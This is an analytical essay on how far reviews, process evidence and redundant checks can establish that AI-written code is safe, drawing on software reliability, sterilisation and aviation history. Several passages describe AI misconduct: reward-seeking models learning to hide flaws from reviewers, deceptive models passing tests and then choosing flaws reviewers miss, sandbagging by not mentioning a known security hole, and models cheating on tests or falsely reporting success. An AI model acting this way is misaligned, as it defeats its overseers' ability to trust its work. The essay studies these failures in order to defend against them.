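Reviewers' verdicts can also serve as rewards in training, so that the model learns to write changes that reviewers approve. This training removes only the flaws that reviewers notice.

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 changes are flawed, of which 200 contain ordinary bugs and 100 violate an unwritten rule. Reviewers would catch 90% of the bugs and none of the violations, or 60% of the flaws overall. Training on their verdicts then eliminates 90% of the bugs, leaving 20 bugs and 100 violations. The reviewers would catch only 18 of these 120 flaws, so their detection rate would fall from 60% to 15% even though they still catch the same share of each kind.

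This looks like a success to the developer, because the rate at which reviews find flaws falls from 1.8% to 0.18%. Anyone still using the old detection rate would estimate that 30 flaws remain, when there are 120. The batch is over the limit, but it would get through 299 reviews without a rejection about 58% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the model never learns to hide flaws. A model that seeks reward, as the later o3 checkpoints tended to, might also learn which flaws reviewers overlook and produce more of them. Trębacz and colleagues use one checker for training and a different one for reviewing finished work, partly because a model that learns to score well with its grader may pick up habits that make its code harder to review. They also watch for signs that Codex is learning to get around its own reviewer, which runs on the same underlying model. They can't measure this directly,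 so they compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in AI-written and human-written code. The two rates have stayed similar so far, but a flaw that the reviewer never notices wouldn't affect the comparison.

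## What if failures are too rare to find by sampling?

The developer can tolerate 100 flawed changes a month as long as each one does limited damage, but a single change that exposed every customer's invoices might put the company out of business. If the model writes such a change once in 100,000, there is about a 70% chance of at least one among the 120,000 changes it writes in a year. Staff review 3,600 of those changes, and the chance that their sample includes one is less than 4%.

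### The rule of three

If a share p of all changes contain a catastrophic flaw, the chance that n randomly chosen changes are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the developer needs this chance to be 5% or less. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

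By the rule of three, n outputs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, the developer needs 299 flawless reviews to show that the rate is below 1%, and many more to rule out rarer failures.

| Rate the developer wants to rule out | Reviews without such a flaw | Time at 300 reviews a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
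| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 83 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 833 years |

Hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would take 25 years to write 3 million changes. If reviewers notice only 60% of such flaws, the figure in the last row rises to 5 million reviews.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by estimating how long a system will keep working. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability, a system that has run for time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. After two years without a catastrophic leak, the developer therefore has even odds of another two years without one, and a one in six chance of another ten.

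An observer who already has good reason to think the system is reliable can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reason, not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million essentially has to believe this before the test starts. So for very rare failures, the overseer has to rely on something other than output checks, and process evidence is the obvious candidate.

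### A billion hours

Aviation's target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show that a system meets it, testers with a single copy would have to run it for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA did the calculation for a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met that target would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. With ten copies running day and night, testers would expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

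Testing can still take too long when testers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after testers removed the first bug to less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

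Testing finds the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A test of one copy would almost certainly miss any particular one of these faults. But if customers ran 5,000 copies, each fault would cause an error about once a year.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that can receive inputs much faster in testing than in use. If a system receives one input a day in use but testers can try ten a second, they could check it against the same target in about 16 months. AI models look promising in this respect because a developer can have a model write practice changes much faster than it needs real ones, but somebody or something still has to decide whether each practice change is right.

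Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt is now whether the program that judges the results is trustworthy. At the price of Shen and colleagues' most thorough AI reviews, 3 million reviews would cost only $360,000. But that reviewer missed nearly half of the wrong changes, and it would raise about 180,000 false alarms, enough to occupy the developer's staff for 50 years. If there is also a 1% chance that the reviewer can't recognise a certain kind of leak at all, no number of clean reviews will remove that doubt.

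Habli and colleagues report that, in practice, testing before release can generally show that software fails less than once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini object to treating such figures as a fixed limit, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. For the developer, the relevant limit is 300 reviews a month.

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use, and in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. An engineer can load a bridge with more than the heaviest expected traffic and infer that it will hold lighter loads. Software generally doesn't allow this inference, because it fails on particular combinations of events that may look ordinary. Deliberate faults can be even harder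 to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a fault that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

### Trusting the steriliser's records

Makers of sterile medicines have relied on process evidence for decades. Suppose 1% of the bottles in a batch of intravenous fluid are contaminated, and the manufacturer tests 20 chosen at random. All 20 will be clean 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Even if 10% are contaminated, a sample of 20 passes one time in eight, as *Use of spore strips for monitoring the sterilization of bottled fluids* (1978) points out. A clean sample also doesn't prove that the steriliser worked, because those bottles may have contained no bacteria before sterilisation.

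Records from the steriliser can be much stronger evidence, because the effect of heat on bacteria is well understood. In an autoclave, a pressure vessel filled with steam, each minute at a given temperature kills about the same share of the bacterial spores still alive. The time needed to kill 90% is called the decimal reduction value, which appears in official guidance such as NHS Scotland's *SHTM 2010 Part 5* (2001).

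Suppose heat kills 90% of the remaining spores every minute and each bottle starts with 1,000 spores. After 15 minutes, the expected number of survivors per bottle is 10³ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁻¹², or about one survivor per trillion bottles. Showing this by sampling would take 3 trillion bottles. A laboratory can instead measure how quickly the spores die in the first few minutes, while many are left to count, and extrapolate. DCVMN (2015), a network of vaccine manufacturers, teaches that an autoclave can give even better assurance than one in a trillion. Once the manufacturer has validated the process, the record of temperature, time and pressure confirms that sterilisation took place.

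Regulators therefore let some manufacturers release a batch based on these records, without testing any bottles for sterility. This is called parametric release. Annex 17 of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice allows it only for products sterilised in their final containers. The manufacturer must validate the process, get the regulator's approval, monitor how many microbes are present before sterilisation, keep sterilised and unsterilised goods apart, and control any changes to the process. If the records show that a cycle fell outside its limits, the manufacturer can't release the batch, even if it passes a sterility test.

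Parametric release still depends on the instruments. *Use of spore strips* describes failed cycles that both the instruments and the sterility tests had missed. The experimenters found them by placing strips of spores among the bottles and checking whether the spores survived. Similarly, the developer plants known flaws to test its monitor.

A correct record can also leave out the part of the process that went wrong. *Microbiological Contamination of Medicinal Products* describes an American outbreak in 1970 and 1971 that caused an estimated 2,000 to 8,000 bloodstream infections. About a tenth of the patients died during the infection or soon after. Abbott Laboratories had started using a new liner in its bottle caps, and bacteria got into the liners while the bottles cooled in the autoclave, so even a perfect record of the heating would not have shown the problem.

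### The Devonport deaths

In 1972, five patients died at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth, England, after receiving contaminated dextrose (sugar) solution made by Evans Medical. *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution. The Devonport Incident* (Meers, Calder and colleagues, 1973) attributes at least four of the deaths to shock caused by bacterial toxins.

The company had put the bottles through an autoclave the year before. According to the Science Museum's *Remembering the Devonport incident 50 years on*, the machine was faulty and properly sterilised only the bottles on the top two shelves. Quality control staff then took all their test bottles from the top shelf, found nothing wrong, and released the whole batch. Some bacteria had survived on the lower shelf. In experiments by Meers and colleagues, bacteria of the kinds found in the bottles reached about 10 million per millilitre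 within three weeks at room temperature; the company's bottles took eleven months to reach the hospital.

The contamination was not rare. In the parliamentary debate on the deaths (Hansard, 1972), the MP David Owen said that 666 bottles from this part of the batch had gone out. Investigators had traced only 155, and about a third of those were contaminated, roughly as expected if one shelf in three had failed. At that rate, five bottles chosen at random would have included a contaminated one 87% of the time, and twenty would all have been clean only about once in 3,300 tries. A small sample should have exposed the fault if someone had taken it from the whole load and the laboratory could detect the bacteria.

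The process had been failing for longer. A government-appointed committee under the barrister Cecil Clothier published its *Report of the Committee appointed to inquire into the circumstances* in 1972. Patel and Chotai summarise its findings in *Documentation and Records* (2011). Operators had changed how they ran the autoclave and passed the change on by word of mouth, so it never appeared in the written procedure. They also regularly departed from the written instructions in other ways, often to make up for faulty equipment. Maintenance was poor, and the staff didn't properly understand how the autoclave worked. Anyone who judged the process by its written instructions would have been judging a process the factory no longer followed.

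The committee blamed human failings ranging from "simple carelessness to poor management of men and plant". It also thought that too many people regarded sterilisation as an easy job that unskilled workers could do with simple equipment and little supervision. People who held that opinion would have thought it safe to trust the process without looking closely at it.

The deaths led to a thorough overhaul of how hospitals and manufacturers manage sterilisers, according to NHS Scotland's *SHTM 2010 Part 1* (2001). Patel and Chotai say the incident helped establish validation, in which a manufacturer shows that a process works and identifies the measurements that must stay within limits. Inspectors also gained an explicit legal right to enter factories. But Keith Joseph, the minister responsible, told Parliament that no practicable inspection system could catch every error.

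A second case that spring looked much more like a failure that sampling can't find. Hansard (1972) records that a manufacturer tested and released a batch of 7,000 bottles, and that one later turned up contaminated at a hospital in Kettering. Nobody had established the cause at the time. If it was the only contaminated bottle, a random sample of 20 had about a 0.3% chance of including it.

The developer could repeat the Devonport mistake by reviewing changes from only one team. If the monitor had stopped working for a different team, neither the reviews nor the written procedure, under which the monitor reads everything, would show the problem.

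### Does the aircraft standard work?

Aircraft software has no equivalent of the decimal reduction value, but it has had to meet an even stricter target than most medicines could demonstrate by testing. Rushby explains one way to derive the target of one failure in a billion hours, which is a safety budget rather than a measured rate. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophes. For none of them to be likely during the fleet's lifetime, each must happen less than about once in a billion hours.

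The DO-178 guidelines prescribe a process and don't require a measured failure rate. Habli and colleagues quote DO-178B as stating that meeting one of its levels doesn't imply any particular failure rate. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described this arrangement, somewhat unkindly by their own account, as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting an insufficient method because nobody can prove the requirement is met. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, who was head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

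The best argument for the guidelines is the safety record. When Rushby wrote, around 2012, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error, at least among airlines operating to North American and Western European standards. Software had also prevented many crashes. Half of all deaths in aviation had come from accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground, and a new generation of ground-proximity warnings had largely ended them.

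That record ended when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that was working as its designers had specified repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

Rushby had already found this weakness in less serious incidents. Essentially all the flight software failures he knew of came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, where the software met requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. The guidelines seem to be good at making code match its specification, but a flawed specification can still get through. Rushby estimated from the incidents that recent aircraft software might fail about once in 10 million hours or more often. That would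 be at least 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure, although most of these incidents were far from catastrophic.

Daniels complains that nobody has published the evidence needed to judge how well the guidelines work. DO-178B had been in use for 22 years, and there were no public figures for the defect rate at any of its levels. The one comparison he could find used automated analysis to look for anomalies in code written to the two highest levels, A and B, and found no significant difference. This is weaker evidence against the guidelines than it sounds, because level B has only one objective fewer than level A. Comparing level A with level D, which has fewer than half as many objectives, would be more informative.

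Daniels proposes an experiment that could provide one. Separate teams would check the same piece of open-source software to different levels and count the defects they found for the effort they spent. He doesn't want to abandon the guidelines. Nobody knows which activities matter, so he worries that companies looking for savings will drop an essential one.

Graydon and Holloway argue in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that a good safety record can't settle whether a software safety standard works. Careful developers might both follow the standard and write safe software, so the good record might be due to their care rather than the standard. At a workshop they organised, several participants thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe systems without the standards. A standard that worked for older aircraft might also work less well for systems with more complex software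 or more autonomy.

Some of the credit for the safety record probably belongs to people outside the software process. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 that pitched up and down violently after a sensor unit failed. The pilot switched off the autopilot and landed normally. Investigators study such incidents closely and publish what they learn, and Rushby considers this one of the main reasons for the industry's success. The safety record is therefore evidence for the whole system and not for the guidelines alone.

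Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be measured for some software but not all, and that where it can, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. Similarly, the developer with 10,000 code changes can't measure how often the model exposes the whole customer database, but it can measure how often the model omits a permission check, a much more common mistake that could lead to the same disaster.

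### Mechanism and experience

AI developers have no equivalent of the known rate at which a steriliser kills spores. Kutasov and colleagues cut one kind of misbehaviour from about 3% to about 1% by using roughly three times as much training data. Nobody can extrapolate from this result to a rate of one in a million, because there is no known law by which each further batch of data removes the same share of the remaining misbehaviour. What remains might be of a different kind that the data does not affect. Spores also vary in their resistance to heat, but laboratories can measure the most resistant ones and set the steriliser accordingly.

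Experience is a weaker basis for trust than a known mechanism, even where there is plenty of it. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. Starting from no opinion about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

If a supplier has released eight models without a catastrophe, that record gives a 90% chance that the ninth will also be free of one. The remaining 10% chance of catastrophe is far above one in a million. The 90% figure also assumes that the ninth model resembles the first eight, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that no one has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Generations of aircraft are 10 or 20 years apart, according to Rushby, whereas leading AI developers release a new major model every few months.

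A widely used AI model accumulates experience very quickly, which is one advantage AI has over aviation. If 300 companies each made 10,000 changes a month with the same model, they would make 3 million a month in total. By the rule of three, a month without a catastrophic flaw would support a rate below one in a million. For this to hold, the companies would have to do similar work, use the same safeguards, and recognise and report every catastrophic flaw, as airlines report accidents. But an invoice leak is easier to miss than a plane crash. It might go unnoticed for four months, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

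## When do process evidence and output checks fail together?

Process evidence and output checks are both imperfect, but each can catch problems the other misses. If each misses one problem in ten and they fail independently, together they miss only one in a hundred. They can miss far more if they have a common cause of failure, meaning one underlying fault that defeats both.

Suppose that in 95% of cases the process evidence and the output checks each miss a problem 10% of the time, independently. In the other 5%, a shared cause makes each miss it 90% of the time. For the developer, the cause might be that neither the monitor's designers nor the reviewers have heard of a rule about who may see which invoices.

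| | Ordinary cases (95%) | Common cause (5%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process evidence misses the problem | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| Output checks miss the problem | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| Both miss it | 1% | 81% | 5% |

Five percent of problems get past both process evidence and output checks, and about four-fifths of these joint failures come from the rare cases with a common cause. Someone who measured the two separately would find that each misses 14%, multiply the rates, and wrongly conclude that only 2% get past both.

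The audit risk formula still works here if detection risk is the reviews' failure rate on problems that have already got past the safeguards. That rate is 36%, and multiplying it by the safeguards' 14% failure rate gives a 5% chance that a problem gets past both. The reviews miss so many of these problems because 32% of them involve the common cause, compared with 5% of all problems.

Making both methods better at ordinary problems hardly helps. If the developer halves each method's miss rate on ordinary problems to 5%, the joint miss rate falls only from 5% to 4.3%. Multiplying the two methods' overall miss rates would give a fall from 2% to 0.9%. Halving the chance of the common cause instead would cut the actual joint rate from 5% to 3%.

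Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. They also compared seven methods of making AI models safe against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model learning early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. By their analysis, the same five conditions could defeat all three of the methods that fit most easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. Dung and Mai call this comparison exploratory, and it rests on argument, not experiments. But a supplier that uses all three methods probably shouldn't get credit for three separate safeguards.

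Checks can also fail together when no single fault causes both failures. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses experiments showing that separately developed programs for the same task don't fail independently. The usual explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance between the inputs' difficulty for one program and their difficulty for the other. In the table above, the covariance is 3 percentage points.

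Difficulty has to vary a lot before this matters much. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the bugs visible in the changed lines and 53% of the others, roughly the difference that Yang and colleagues found for AI reviewers. If the two kinds of bug are equally common, 19% of bugs get past both reviewers, while multiplying their average miss rates gives 17%. Serious errors in this estimate come from flaws that nearly every reviewer misses.

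### Models that make the same mistakes

A second opinion from another AI model may repeat the first model's mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

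The developer can't use these percentages to calculate how often reviewers fail together. Two reviewers who approve a flawed change have failed together whatever their reasons, so the developer needs to know how often models go wrong on the same items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Consulting all three models was only slightly more informative than consulting one.

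Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though presumably some of those answers were lucky guesses. This suggests the developer should investigate a change when any AI reviewer objects, not only when most do. That would catch more flaws but also produce more false alarms than the staff could investigate.

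Models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, according to both Kim and colleagues and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). This is a problem because people rely more on AI reviewers as models' mistakes get harder for people to see.

Shared mistakes can also make process evidence unreliable. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, using the grader's own answers as the answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. If a supplier grades its coding model with a related model, the flaw rate it reports may therefore be too low. A developer who then uses the same grader to review code will miss the same flaws, and the review will seem to confirm the supplier's figure.

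### A channel that might be perfect

Multiplying probabilities is legitimate in one arrangement. Littlewood and Rushby developed their argument from the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor by itself. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it is fault-free, so regulators required only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 times it is needed. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

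Call the complex system A, and let pA be the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the reactor must shut down. Call the simple system B. It may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it operates, and pB is the probability that it isn't. Littlewood and Rushby prove that if pA and pB are the true values, the probability that the whole system fails on a random occasion is at most

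pA × pB.

The proof has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the whole system can't fail. A failure therefore requires both that A fails on this occasion and that B is imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so the proof assumes the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about its whole design and is the same on every occasion. It gives no information about whether this particular occasion is a hard one, so the chance that A fails is still pA, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

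The third step needs B's probability of imperfection and wouldn't work with its failure rate. If B fails on an occasion, that occasion is probably hard, so A is more likely to fail too. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) use two urns to explain why A's failure is independent of B's imperfection. One urn contains all the occasions the system could face, with black balls for those on which A fails. The other contains all the programs that B's developers could have written, with black balls for the imperfect ones. Drawing a black ball from the second urn doesn't make drawing one from the first any more likely.

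The developer could use the theorem for the small program that checks who owns an invoice before releasing it. Suppose the code the model writes would wrongly grant one in 1,000 requests for somebody else's invoice, and there is a 1% chance that the small program has any fault. Then at most one such request in 100,000 succeeds.

### Doubts about the numbers

The theorem assumes that someone knows pA and pB. In practice, people have only opinions about them, which may be linked. If A fails during testing, an assessor may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, which is a reason to doubt B as well.

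This makes the true risk higher than the product of the two averages. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that everyone understood the invoice rules well and that everyone understood them badly. If they understood them well, pA is 0.02% and pB is 0.2%. If they understood them badly, pA is 0.18% and pB is 1.8%. The averages are still 0.1% and 1%, with a product of 1 in 100,000, but the average of the two products is 1.6 in 100,000. The table at the start of this section shows the same effect on a larger scale.

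Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting all the shared doubts into a third number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They assume that with such a fault A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. The probability of failure is then at most

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates for the case without a common fault. They consider values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB plausible for a well-designed system, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. If PA and PB were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C. British nuclear guidance recommends the same 1 in 100,000 as the lowest figure that assessors should claim for common causes.

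For the developer, C could easily be the largest number. The model's code and the small program may get the customer's identity from the same login system. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the login system mistakes one customer for another, the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the product. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns about guards that rely on input data similar to that used by the AI component they guard.

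A flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows how a shared fault can hide in a system with several safeguards. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The healthier of the two fuel computers was supposed to be in charge, but the one that took charge couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and could have warned the crew, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace these failures to one mistaken idea about how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy. The developer would make a similar mistake by having the monitor skip any change logged as having passed its tests, if the model can write to the log.

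Littlewood and Povyakalo offer another way to combine the estimates, which doesn't require independent opinions. The rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that pB is too, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million times. The rule doesn't limit how high the failure probability could be in the other 15%, so it can't give an overall probability of failure.

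### Could a trained model be the perfect channel?

The theorem would be much more useful if B could be an AI reviewer, but a single missed flaw shows that a reviewer is imperfect. That makes pB 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing beyond pA. Littlewood and Rushby require developers to replace B if a test reveals even one failure in it. Every AI reviewer studied by Shen and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues missed flaws, usually a large share of them.

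Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement from perfect to "quasi-perfect", which means having a failure rate below some tiny number ε. If pB is now the probability that B isn't quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

Their example is a reactor protection system that expects about 100 demands in its lifetime. With ε at 1 in 10,000, a quasi-perfect channel would have about a 99% chance of never failing in that time. A trained model could in principle be quasi-perfect, but to show this by testing alone, it would have to catch about 30,000 flaws in a row, by the rule of three. Current AI reviewers would be unlikely to catch even 30 in a row.

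A case for perfection can use evidence other than testing, and Littlewood and Rushby expect it to rest mainly on extreme simplicity, detailed analysis and formal proof. This approach requires near-complete understanding of the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. For now, "possibly perfect" seems a reasonable description of a small guard program but not of a trained model.

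A guard can work perfectly and still cause harm if it checks the wrong property. In May 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had detected a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second and, as its designers had specified, treated this as impossible and reset the equipment supplying the data. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The developer's guard could likewise apply its rule perfectly and lock an accountant out of a client's invoices on the day taxes are due.

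### Ten papers with one assumption

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) applies the problem of shared errors to AI safety research. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into whether the next model is safe, and their results are combined into an overall estimate of the risk. The paper argues that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

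Process evidence and output checks can fail together on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people consistently misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test of deceptive behaviour "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model.

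Errors in separate pieces of research can share a cause because the agents have the same weights and training data, the human reviewers have the same biases, and the papers use the same methods and concepts. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

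An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the overseer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper's reassuring result is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. If the overseer treats the ten papers as independent, that chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would look reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and another thousand papers based on the same theory wouldn't get it below 9%.

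Links like this can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. These dependencies can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once. An overseer could simplify the problem by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them, which might be another agent.

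The paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how correlated the research would be. It cites results for older models on very hard tasks as evidence that models already produce misleading work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

The argument applies less strongly to most of the developer's work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields later experience exposes earlier mistakes. Customers will soon complain about a broken invoice template, for example. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about decisions where the first serious mistake could be catastrophic. For the developer, that means the rare change that exposes every customer's invoices. It also means any judgement based on the supplier's safety research, if the supplier's models did much of that research.

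### How the two kinds of evidence help each other

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because process evidence and output checks can make up for each other's weaknesses, as in his example of the employee who might be hiding bugs.

Suppose the developer's reviewers miss 10% of innocent flaws and 90% of deliberately hidden ones. If there is a 20% chance that the model is deceptive and hides its flaws, the reviewers have a 26% chance of missing a given flaw. The developer then gets process evidence from a test that flags a deceptive model 95% of the time and never flags an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 1%, and the reviewers' chance of missing a flaw falls to 11%, even though they haven't changed how they review.

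This doesn't contradict Bowkis and colleagues. The combination works because the reviews deal with mistakes and the process evidence deals with motives. It stops working if one cause defeats both, as deliberate deception by the model could.

A deceptive model that recognises tests can behave well in them. If the test exposes only 10% of deceptive models, a pass lowers the chance that the model is deceptive only from 20% to 18%, and reviewers still have a 25% chance of missing a flaw. A deceptive model that makes the process evidence unreliable in this way also writes the flaws that reviewers are worst at finding.

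The proof of Littlewood and Rushby's theorem fails here at its third step, even though whether a model is deceptive is a fact about the whole model, much like whether a channel is perfect. Learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the probability that A will fail, but learning that a model is deceptive makes it much more likely that reviewers will miss its flaws, because it chooses flaws with the reviewers in mind. If the chance of deception is 1%, the developer has to multiply it by the 90% miss rate for hidden flaws, not by the 10% rate for innocent ones.

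Carlsmith accepts that if process evidence can't withstand a scheming model, output checks have to compensate, and they would have to meet a higher standard than usual. Scientists have a good record of judging work in physics and biology, but they have seldom had to allow for widespread sabotage. A saboteur also has reason to keep a flaw hidden long after the review, whereas a model seeking only approval has no reason to hide it once the work is approved.

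Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and thinks it is much more dangerous to use a scheming model for anything else. The developer's guard program is useful for the same reason, since it blocks a request for the wrong customer's invoice whether the error in the code behind it is accidental or deliberate.

Such a model might also hold back good work it could have done, which researchers call sandbagging, and output checks can miss this. If the model notices an old security hole in the invoicing system and doesn't mention it, all 300 reviews could be clean and accurate, and the hole would still be there.

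### Making the failures less alike

The simplest precaution is to use a reviewer from a different company, but the evidence suggests that this helps only a little. Kim and colleagues estimate that coming from the same company raises the rate at which two models share a wrong answer by about 7 percentage points in their larger set of models and 2 points in the smaller. In the smaller set, switching companies would therefore reduce that rate only from about 62% to 60%. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that auditors with unrelated AI models would catch many more faults, but this gain may be hard to achieve in practice because even models from competing companies seem to share many wrong answers.

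Checking something different may help more than having a different model check the same thing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, cite the North American power blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because they were too similar. Nuclear engineers avoid this by measuring different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure, in separate channels. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor on the A340 should have watched how fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier than a low level in one tank. The developer could record which customer receives each invoice and compare this with a list of owners. That wouldn't prevent the first leak, but it could reveal one that no reviewer had recognised in the code.

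A less accurate check can be worth having if it tends to miss different problems from the other checks. In the example at the start of this section, the output checks miss 14% of problems and share a common cause of failure with the process evidence, so both miss the same 5%. A cruder check that misses 30% of problems, but isn't affected by the common cause, would reduce the share missed by both to 4.2%. Dung and Mai make a similar recommendation for research funding. They favour combining debate with a method that reads and adjusts a model's internal representations, because the conditions that make one fail mostly don't make the other fail. It isn't yet clear that the two can be combined, or that debate works well enough.

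Blind re-checks, in which a second reviewer examines the change without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, the model's explanation or the supplier's test results, may also help because none of these can then mislead both reviewers. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In one study, for example, an AI reviewer's comments drew expert developers' attention to whatever it had flagged.

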